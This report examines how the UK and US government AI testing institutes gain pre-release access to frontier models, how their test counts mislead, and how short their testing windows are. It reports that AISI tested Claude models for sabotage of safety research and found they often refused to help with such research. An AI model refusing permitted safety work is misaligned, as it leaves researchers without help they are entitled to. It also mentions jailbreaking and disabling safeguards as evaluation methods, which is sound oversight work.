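# Pre-deployment model access as a performance indicator for government AI safety institutes

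## What is pre-deployment access, and why judge an institute by it?

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside tester to use an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that seek this access to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable. Officials want to learn what a new model can do before its release, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The two main institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their governments often cite the number of models tested when they publicly account for the institutes' work.

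### The two institutes

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a regulator. AISI calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its "About" page lists a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the goodwill of developers. AISI staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

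The American body is on its third name. The Biden administration established it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, ExecutiveGov reported, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI on 3 June 2025, dropping the word "safety", as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It stayed inside NIST. In 2026 the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and the centre's name changed to match. It is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change came some time between late June, when the press still used the old name, and 12 October. Much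 of the public record still uses the abbreviation CAISI, as does this report.

According to NIST, CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. As of June 2026, the centre had no statute of its own. A House committee had just advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

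Its place in government is also less settled than AISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being appointed in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the reporter that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a news report that three senior officials would move there.

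### One test from start to finish

Before an institute tests an unreleased model, it agrees terms with the developer. CAISI does this through memoranda of understanding. According to a March 2026 briefing (NIST, 2026), these provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of the results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. The waiver matters because much of the testers' work would get an ordinary customer banned, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, namely training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

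The institute then prepares for testing. The fullest public account of this stage is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post about its first year of testing. Because a release date may be close, AISI staff design, review and approve their experiments before they receive the model. They also draft the report, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make, and leave open only the details they can't settle in advance, such as the exact prompts. They give each company and each exercise a code name so that people outside the team do not learn which unreleased model they are testing.

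Next the developer supplies a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training, which may differ from the one customers eventually get. AISI has said it wants both the version the developer plans to deploy and a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The helpful-only model is an example of a pre-mitigation version, which has safeguards reduced or removed so that tests can also reveal capabilities that refusals would hide. The access window is the period before release when the tester can use the model.

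AISI described its test runs as coming in tiers, though it called the scheme a pilot and an ideal still to be reached:

- Light testing is automated. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks once staff have checked and written up the results. It covers many areas quickly, with low accuracy.
- Standard testing adds manual work and some probing by experts, and takes one to two weeks. A worrying or surprising result in the light tier triggers it.
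- Elevated testing, for large jumps in capability, can include studies of whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search alone. It can take several weeks.

The tests vary. In some, the model answers open-ended questions, and a second model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. In others, the model acts as an agent with software tools and has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In all of them, testers face the problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. They rewrite prompts, supply tools, bypass safeguards, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to eliciting a model's full abilities.

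The institute reports to the developer, ideally while there is still time to act. The lead time is the number of days between that report and the release. It is easily confused with the access window, which runs from the day the tester receives the model to the release. Suppose a tester receives a model on 1 March and reports on 15 March, and the developer plans to release it on 18 March. The access window is 17 days, but the lead time is only three. Any problem that takes longer than three days to fix will still be in the released model unless the developer delays the release.

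The developer still decides whether to release the model. The AI Security Institute says it supports companies' "safety-related decisions", and in an early post it judged the science too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe. CAISI also shares findings across government through a taskforce it chairs, which includes security, energy and health agencies whose experts can join its evaluations.

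After that, the institute may or may not publish something, and either is normal. Because CAISI shares its results with developers in confidence, a thorough test and a perfunctory one can result in the same public record, and there may be no public record of either.

### Three depths of access

"Access" also covers very different degrees of contact with a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort these into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

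With **black-box access**, the tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes out before answering, but cannot see its internals. This can still give a tester far more than a paying customer gets, since Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models, checkpoints from different points in training and the power to switch off safety filters as black-box methods.

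**Grey-box access** lets the tester see or change some of the model's internals. For example, the tester might fine-tune the model on their own data or see its log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Log-probabilities help testers find rare behaviour. If a model would give a dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a tester who samples a hundred answers will probably miss it, but might detect it by reading the probabilities.

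**White-box access** lets testers see all of the model's internal states and the signals that training uses to adjust it, and fine-tune the model towards any objective they choose. It allows the most accurate tests but carries the greatest risk to the developer's secrets, because a tester might reconstruct parts of the model.

Deeper access is meant to avoid false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous capability. Charnock and colleagues distinguish depth from how much time the tester gets and from what the developer tells the tester about the model, such as its training data or the results of the company's own tests. An institute could do well on one of these three and badly on the others, and a count of the models it accessed would not show the difference.

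### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

People who assess public programmes usually separate what goes into a programme from what the staff do, what they produce and what changes as a result. A model test divides up like this:

| Stage | In a model test | What someone could count |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The developer supplies a checkpoint; the institute brings staff, money and computing | Agreements signed, models supplied, days of access |
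| Activity | Staff run the tests and check the results | Test runs, hours of expert probing |
| Output | The institute finishes the test and delivers its findings | Tests completed, reports delivered or published |
| Outcome | The developer fixes a weakness or delays a release; a government prepares for a new risk | Weaknesses fixed, harm avoided |

Pre-deployment access is an input to an institute's work, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists it among its resources, alongside funding and computing power. The number of models an institute receives can differ from its output of completed tests, and from the number of tests that lead developers to make changes. For example, an institute might receive ten models in a year, finish six tests before release, and see developers change something because of two of them. All three figures would be accurate, but the number of models received would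 look best in a press release.

None of these figures shows how many relevant models were released. Coverage accounts for this by measuring the share of relevant releases that an institute tested beforehand. An institute that tested ten models has much higher coverage if twelve were released than if sixty were.

### The case for counting access

Pre-deployment access is still a reasonable indicator, partly because it can be counted. A developer either supplied a model before release or did not, and both sides know the date. Preventing attacks is the outcome everybody cares about, but it is much harder to observe, because nobody can identify the attacks that would have happened if a company had not tightened its safeguards.

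An institute also needs access before it can do any pre-release testing. Without it, testers must wait for the commercial product, and Charnock and colleagues describe the disadvantages of waiting. Safeguards on the public version can hide the model's capabilities, usage limits can leave too few results for sound statistics, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, the public already has it. The number of unreleased models an institute had access to is therefore an upper limit on how many it tested before release. If that number is zero, the institute did no pre-release testing, but any higher number doesn't establish how many models it actually tested.

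The number of models supplied also indicates how willing companies are to cooperate. AISI cannot compel access and CAISI works by voluntary agreement, so companies choose to supply each model, even though doing so exposes trade secrets, ties up their staff and may delay a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI's whole operating model as revolving around this kind of access, so a fall in the number would be an early sign of trouble.

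This is probably the best of these arguments, but its weakness is that companies also benefit from giving access. As Charnock and colleagues note, they increasingly use the results of outside tests to show governments and others that their models are safe enough to release. A company can mention government testing in a launch announcement after a week of black-box access as easily as after a month with the internals open, so it has an incentive to offer the least burdensome access that still lets it do so. Cooperation also isn't always up to the developer. In October 2026, the US government reportedly withdrew a request that American companies not share unreleased models with AISI (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

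### An achievement, but not an official indicator

Both governments cite testing and access as achievements. In DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), the permanent secretary, Emran Mian, who is the department's most senior civil servant, wrote that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers" and grown to over 100 technical staff. The tests are an output, while the agreements and staff are inputs. The minister, Liz Kendall, did not mention AISI in her own statement in the report, which covered investment, skills and children's safety online. In the US, when NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, it also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

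A performance indicator is a measure that a department defines in advance and reports on every year, unlike a claim of success in a foreword. Neither DSIT's 2025–26 annual report nor NIST's budget submission for 2027 contains an indicator based on pre-deployment access.

DSIT reports on twelve metrics, from research spending to 4G coverage. AISI's work falls under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only metric is the percentage of adults who say they came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. It stood at 66% in mid-2025, and the number of frontier models AISI tests does not affect it. DSIT may have an internal target for access, since it agreed an Outcome Delivery Plan for the year but did not publish it. The department is also revising its metrics, but it draws them from official statistics and other public sources, so an access metric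 would first need a public record of access.

The US has a formal measure for CAISI, which counts published reports rather than pre-deployment access. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of the centre's existing $11 million and proposes to judge the result by the number of "published rapid testing and evaluation reports of frontier AI models". With the extra money, the target is 8 reports in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 12 in each of the three years after that. Without it, the target is 4 a year, rising to 5 from 2029.

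That is an output measure, and pre-deployment access barely affects it. A confidential test of an unreleased American model adds nothing to the total, however good the test was, unless CAISI publishes a report. A published assessment of a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 does count, even though its maker, Z.ai, had released it for anyone to download and CAISI needed no permission to test it. The measure also has a more basic problem. By November 2026, ABC News reported, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems had stopped.

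## How many models have the institutes tested before release?

Nobody outside the two governments can give this number. AISI and CAISI have both published running totals of their tests, but those totals include models that were already public, and neither institute has published a separate count for unreleased models. In its public list of posts, AISI labels only three tests of named models as pre-release, though the real number is almost certainly a good deal higher.

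### The published totals

AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024 and first reported a number that May. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed", without naming the model or its developer. He treated AISI's April tests of some publicly available models as a separate exercise.

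The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in a post on early lessons that by October 2024 it had "conducted several pre-deployment tests", which it listed separately from its published results on four models. Three weeks later, in *Our First Year*, AISI director Oliver Ilott and chief technology officer Jade Leung wrote: "In our first year, we've conducted evaluations on 16 models." They explained that AISI worked with companies on their most advanced models and also regularly tested public ones, so the 16 seems to include both. Unless "several" meant a dozen or more, a good part of the 16 were already public.

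The next total came almost a year later. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament dated 28 October, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) stated that "AISI has tested over 30 models from leading AI companies". In December, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the figure as "more than 30 frontier systems", while AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote "more than 30 of the world's most advanced models" in *Our 2025 year in review*. Narayan (2026) again gave "over 30 models" in another written answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 April 2026. DSIT repeated "more than 30" in its annual report, published on 14 July. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute's "About" page gave no total.

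The official British figure stayed at "over 30" for eight and a half months, although AISI published results on at least two newer models in that time, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. The count had risen from 16 models in November 2024 to at least 31 in October 2025, or about 1.3 a month. At that pace, AISI would have reached nearly 40 by the end of April 2026. Either testing slowed a lot or officials stopped updating the number, and the second seems more likely. Ministers can safely keep saying "over 30" because it stays true however many models AISI adds, but for the same reason it is a poor way to track the institute's work.

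The only total for CAISI comes from NIST, which announced on 5 May 2026 that the centre had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on leading models not yet released.

| Date | Institute | Figure | Unit | Before or after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AISI | 1 | Model | Before |
| October 2024 | AISI | "Several" | Tests | Before |
| November 2024 | AISI | 16 | Models | Apparently both |
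| October 2025 | AISI | Over 30 | Models | Both |
| December 2025 | AISI | More than 30 | Models or "systems" | Both |
| April 2026 | AISI | Over 30 | Models | Not stated |
| May 2026 | CAISI | More than 40 | Evaluations | Both |
| July 2026 | AISI | More than 30 | Models | Not stated |

Only the two earliest entries are counts of pre-deployment tests alone, and one of those isn't a number.

### What the totals mix together

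The word "such" in the American figure refers to the previous sentence, where NIST described agreements that allow evaluation before release, assessment after release "and other research". The 40 could come from any of these. NIST said only that some of the 40 involved unreleased models.

It is also unclear what counts as one evaluation. AISI's Trends Report often uses the word for a single set of tasks, such as a bank of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. An institute that counted this way could report half a dozen evaluations of one model. CAISI may mean all the testing of one model, in which case 40 evaluations would be close to 40 models. But if it counted cybersecurity, biology and chemistry separately, 14 models would be enough to pass 40. Tom's Hardware reported the figure as "more than 40 model assessments", which readers could easily take to mean 40 models.

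AISI counts models, but it tested many of them after release. The Trends Report covers models released from 2022 onwards, and AISI has only existed since November 2023, so it can't have tested the oldest ones before release. Both institutes also test open-weight models, which anyone can download once the developer has published them. A letter of 26 June 2026 from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites two published CAISI evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them appeared on 1 May 2026, four days before NIST announced its total. These tests are useful for comparing Chinese and American models, but they don't show whether companies give the institutes early access to models.

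Adding the British and American totals would introduce another error, because some models would be counted twice. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and each can fairly include both models in its own figure. Ilott and Leung mentioned "several joint testing exercises" with the US government in their first-year post, so the overlap may be larger. The institutes have since jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model. No published list identifies the duplicates, so a combined total of "more than 70" would be wrong by an unknown amount.

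### How one model becomes eight tests

An invented example shows how much the counting rule can change the result. Suppose a developer trains one model, Heron, and sells it as two products. Heron Public has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Heron Research has weaker ones and is available only to vetted laboratories. The developer gives an institute an early and a late checkpoint of each product, and the institute tests every checkpoint in two risk areas, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

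| What the institute counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying models | 1 | 1 |
| Products | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Checkpoints of each product | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Risk areas tested at each checkpoint | 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |

The institute did the same work in every row. If a second government took part in all of that work and published its own total, the sum of the two totals would be anywhere from 2 to 16.

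In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Anyone counting the models tested has to decide whether such a pair is one model or two.

An institute could reasonably count underlying models for capability tests and products for safeguard tests, as long as it published the rule and kept to it. A test of what the model knows about viruses, run without its safeguards, should give much the same result for both products, so counting it twice would inflate the total. But a jailbreak that fails against the public product may work against the restricted one, so testing the safeguards on both gives the institute separate information about each.

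AISI's own work raises the same problem. In early 2026 it tested seven language models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts a long attack. This could be counted as one study, seven models, or fourteen pairings of a model with a range. It presumably added between zero and seven to the DSIT total, depending on how many of the models AISI had already counted.

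### The tests on the public record

Totals are easier to interpret alongside the tests an institute has named. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of blog posts, contains three that the institute labels as pre-release tests of a particular model.

| Model | Developer | Tested by | AISI's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | AISI and CAISI | 19 November 2024 |
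| o1 | OpenAI | AISI and CAISI | 18 December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | AISI | 26 November 2025 |

The three models that AISI has named are less than a tenth of the "over 30" total. The unnamed model from early 2024 would bring the count to four, unless it is already among the three. For CAISI, the comparison is between two joint tests and more than 40 evaluations, although the two figures may not count the same thing.

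Some other cases might belong in the table. AISI has published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which its list does not label as pre-release or post-release. Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify because Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, but not the public, when it announced the model in April 2026. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. This counts as a pre-release test if release means general availability, but it might not if a model is released once any outside customer can use it.

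In January 2026, a parliamentarian submitted a question that assumed Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister who replied did not confirm that AISI had tested Gemini 3 before release.

The three named tests are probably a small part of the total. AISI had already carried out "several" tests by October 2024, before it published any of the three posts. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first model Anthropic had released without submitting it to the institute. If that is right, AISI must have received quite a few earlier Claude models that do not appear in the table. The named tests are also not a random sample, because AISI publishes where commercial and security concerns allow. A count of its posts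 therefore partly measures which results it was free to discuss.

### Why the count needs a denominator

Even a perfect count of pre-release tests needs a denominator, which coverage supplies:

*coverage = relevant models tested before release ÷ all relevant models released in the same period*

Deciding which models count as relevant is hard. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing models, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. It admitted that this could miss other risky systems. It also suggested testing a model again after a big change, such as a new web-search tool or a service that lets customers fine-tune it. If every such change counts as a release, the number of relevant releases grows quickly, and the share tested falls even if the institute does as much testing as before.

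In the US, the public may not see the denominator. According to Budd's letter, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The White House finished a framework for voluntary testing in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages through a records request and a lawsuit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

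Whatever definition of a model an institute picks, it has to use the same one in the numerator and denominator of its coverage rate. In the Heron example, an institute that tested only Heron Public would have 100% coverage if it counted underlying models (one out of one) and 50% if it counted products (one out of two). If it tested both products but divided by the number of underlying models, it could report 200%.

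Outsiders can estimate coverage from system cards, the documents that developers publish with many models to describe their tests and safeguards. For each release in a chosen period, outsiders would record whether the card confirms a government test before release, rules one out or doesn't mention one. The estimate is a range because a developer may have omitted a test from the card at the institute's request. If a developer released eight models, and its cards confirmed tests of three, ruled out tests of two and didn't mention tests of the other three, coverage would be between 38% (3/8) and 75% (6/8).

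Press reports are enough for a rough estimate of AISI's coverage of one developer, Anthropic, in September 2026. They describe two releases that month. Jones reported that the first, Claude Mythos 5.1, came out without going to AISI. Anthropic launched the second, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cited a *Politico* story that the White House had asked Anthropic not to share the model with AISI until US authorities had tested it. On these reports, AISI's coverage of Anthropic that month was zero out of two. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day as Opus 5.5, and the White House reportedly made the same request about them, so including them makes the figure zero out of four.

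This estimate depends on the accuracy of the reporting. *Politico* relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had responded to Kelly by the time of publication. If AISI did get Opus 5.5 quietly before the launch, its coverage of Anthropic was 50%. September was also unusual, since Kelly noted that AISI had typically tested models before release, and the US government reportedly dropped its request in October. All four models were on the market by then, so any later test would count as post-release.

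The estimate does show that a running total can hide a drop in coverage. If Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to bypass AISI, coverage of the company fell from nearly complete to zero within a few weeks. "More than 30" remained true throughout September because a cumulative total can't go down.

The US government might have tested many more of the same releases. A senior US official told *Politico* that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But this statement doesn't confirm that every model was tested, and the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not from CAISI.

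### What outsiders can check

Members of the UK Parliament have asked about individual models. When asked about Gemini 3 and its rivals, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or has access to. He cited commercial and security sensitivities and added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

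Two questions about xAI's Grok also received no direct answer. Asked whether AISI had assessed Grok for harms before its launch, Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, replied on 10 February that AISI regularly tests models across the leading labs, but did not say whether these included Grok or whether the tests took place before launch. Asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok, Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, again declined on 5 March to give a running commentary.

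The government doesn't always refuse to say whether a model was tested. AISI had published its work on the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 less than two months before the January answer, and it published results for Mythos Preview in April. Refusing every time would have a logic to it, because if ministers confirmed every test that had happened and declined to comment on the others, a refusal would amount to a no. In practice, the public hears about the tests that AISI and the developers are willing to discuss, and can't tell whether a missing model was untested or its test was undisclosed.

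Parliamentary committees could in principle examine the records in private, but one had trouble arranging a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a request made almost two months earlier, and had then offered a date when members would be away. This suggests that Parliament can't count on quick answers about the institute's work, but it isn't evidence that AISI was hiding its test records, because the committee was studying AI and the workforce.

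In the US, the public record became thinner in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the new executive order into effect. The *Journal*'s sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. If they were right, the number of evaluations could keep rising without the public record showing it. At least one report did come out after the pause began, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 published on AISI's website in July. That model was open-weight, so the assessment provides no evidence about pre-deployment access.

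Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that businesses had benefited from CAISI's public warnings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. But by his account, the executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when it is appropriate to share the new cyber assessments, even with AI developers and researchers.

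Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for that reason. The *Journal* linked the American pause to officials' growing worry that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy also has a commercial justification, because competitors who learn that a government is testing a company's next model can infer that a launch is probably close.

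Once a model is on sale, neither argument does much to justify withholding the mere fact that AISI tested it before release. Competitors already know about the model, and knowing that it was tested doesn't help an attacker. The better objection is that a complete list would also reveal which companies had declined to take part. AISI depends on their goodwill and might not want to embarrass them, particularly if a company could respond by withholding its next model too. That is a real drawback, but anyone calculating coverage would need to know about the refusals.

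## How much time do testers get, and does it come early enough?

A three-day test adds as much to an institute's coverage as a three-month one. In the cases with a published figure, AISI and CAISI had about a week with each model, and AISI once had only three working days. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has a benchmark of 20 business days. A short access window also leaves the developer little time to act on the findings before release, because the testers first have to finish their work and write it up.

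### The access windows on record

The fullest public list of access windows is miclchen's Substack post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen compiled it with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected the entries. Some entries have independent support. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the same figure as the post for AISI's test. Charnock and colleagues cover Claude Sonnet 4.5, as does the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers.

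The table starts with the government institutes. For comparison, it also includes METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests them for deception.

| Model and release | Tester | Time stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Under a week, from 22 September | Charnock and colleagues; Future of Life Institute |
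| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days, from 13 November | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
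| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday and Anthropic released it the following Monday, so AISI had access for seven days before release and had to fit its testing within that time. Charnock and colleagues give the time as "less than a week" in one passage and as one week in another. For o3, OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks may be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

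All five government entries are for Anthropic's models, which probably reflects which developers publish access times more than which ones give testers the most time. AISI and CAISI also tested GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute, but OpenAI gave a figure only for the outside tester with the longest continuous access, which was between two and three weeks. The institutes may have had that long or only a few days. Anthropic could look worse than its rivals here just because it published its numbers.

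There is no full count of the system cards that omit how long testers had. miclchen left out models without a stated duration and noted only that there were "many". In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of eight developers' flagship models, three had a stated duration (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and five did not. Anthropic gave the date when AISI's access began, Z.ai described outside tests without giving their length, and the institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. System cards alone would probably give a duration for fewer than three of the models, because xAI's figure came from its answers to a questionnaire.

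Governments can be just as vague about how long testers get. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, its overview of the first joint British and American test in 2024, describes the access window only as "a limited period".

### What fits into one week, and what needs four

What testers can do in a week depends on how much they have prepared. Charnock and colleagues argue that one to three weeks is enough to prompt a model by hand, try known attacks and run public benchmarks. Testers can find obvious weaknesses this way and get a rough idea of what the model can do.

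AISI had only eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and used them to test a narrow question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic's own staff used it for that work. AISI had already tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, and it ran both models through coding scenarios using software it had built on Petri, an existing testing tool. It found no sabotage by either model, though both often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. AISI told Anthropic that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios and had not tested for other routes to harm.

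Testing takes longer when runs fail. An AI agent may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because its tools crashed or the target computer never started. Testers have to read the logs to find the cause, fix any fault and run the task again. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to rerun failed tests or adapt existing ones to the new model.

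Developing new tests is even harder in the time available. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the launch due on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. miclchen adds that Apollo's real testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. A count of models accessed would still include this case, although Apollo reached no formal conclusion.

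Testers also need to repeat runs, since a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts, the measured rate is 30%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%, which is too wide to show whether the model is better than its predecessor. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 22% and 40%. Testers can easily repeat automated tests if the developer allows enough use of the model. Human experts can't repeat their work so easily, and the AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that its expert testers usually tried each scenario only once.

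In four weeks, testers can design a test for the particular model, find and fix the test's flaws, run it and repeat it. They also have time for studies with human participants.

### The EU's 20-business-day benchmark

The best-known benchmark for testing time is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. miclchen quotes the Code as setting the appropriate time at 20 business days or longer "for most systemic risks" and testing methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers. Charnock and colleagues presume that they include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation.

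The benchmark applies to developers that have signed the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give those evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. The evaluators don't have to be government institutes, so a developer could give a private company 20 business days and AISI three.

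The duty to use outside evaluators doesn't apply if the developer has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. Because of the word "most", a signatory could also argue that a particular risk or testing method needs less time. Charnock and colleagues read the 20 days as a minimum for most evaluations, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

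AEF-1, a separate industry standard, describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", so a minor model update could reasonably get less. Charnock and colleagues would allow shallower access for a minor update, but they keep the 20 days even at their lowest level of access.

The benchmark is 20 working days, so the table's calendar days have to be converted to working days for comparison. AISI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for five working days before launch, a quarter of the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 for three, or 15%. Its eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 included six working days if AISI was counting weekends. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 20 working days before release, though its testing took three weeks.

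In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days, but some may have. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that a tester had more than five weeks with its model, or over 25 business days. Outsiders can't check this because xAI did not name the tester. Google DeepMind reported that its longest window for Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks, which could be more or less than 20 business days.

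### Why days alone are a poor unit

Ten testers can do more in a week than two, so Charnock and colleagues had to assume a constant number of staff before they could treat longer access as more expert work. Developers also limit how heavily testers can use a model. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had higher limits than customers but still faced caps, such as a maximum number of requests per minute or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per day.

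These caps matter because a model can do more when it has more compute. The best evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026. The institute's earlier study with the testing company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that testers needed large token budgets to measure recent models' cyber abilities.

Testers normally stop an AI agent after it has used a fixed number of tokens and record whether it has solved the task. In the new study, AISI raised that limit in steps and measured how scores changed on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare.

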